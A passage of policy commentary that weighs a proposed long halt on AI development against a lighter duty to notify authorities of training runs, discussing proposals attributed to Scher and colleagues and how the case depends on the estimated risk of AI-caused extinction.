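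The strength of that argument depends largely on the size of the risk. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent. If that is roughly right, a long halt could be worthwhile. If the true figure is a thousand times smaller, the lost medical and economic benefits could easily outweigh the gain in safety.

The arguments about cost are much weaker against a duty to notify, which would not stop any research or close any data centre. Opponents can still object that it would lead to something larger. They have some grounds, since in the path Scher and colleagues describe, notices of training runs come one stage before negotiations on a ban.
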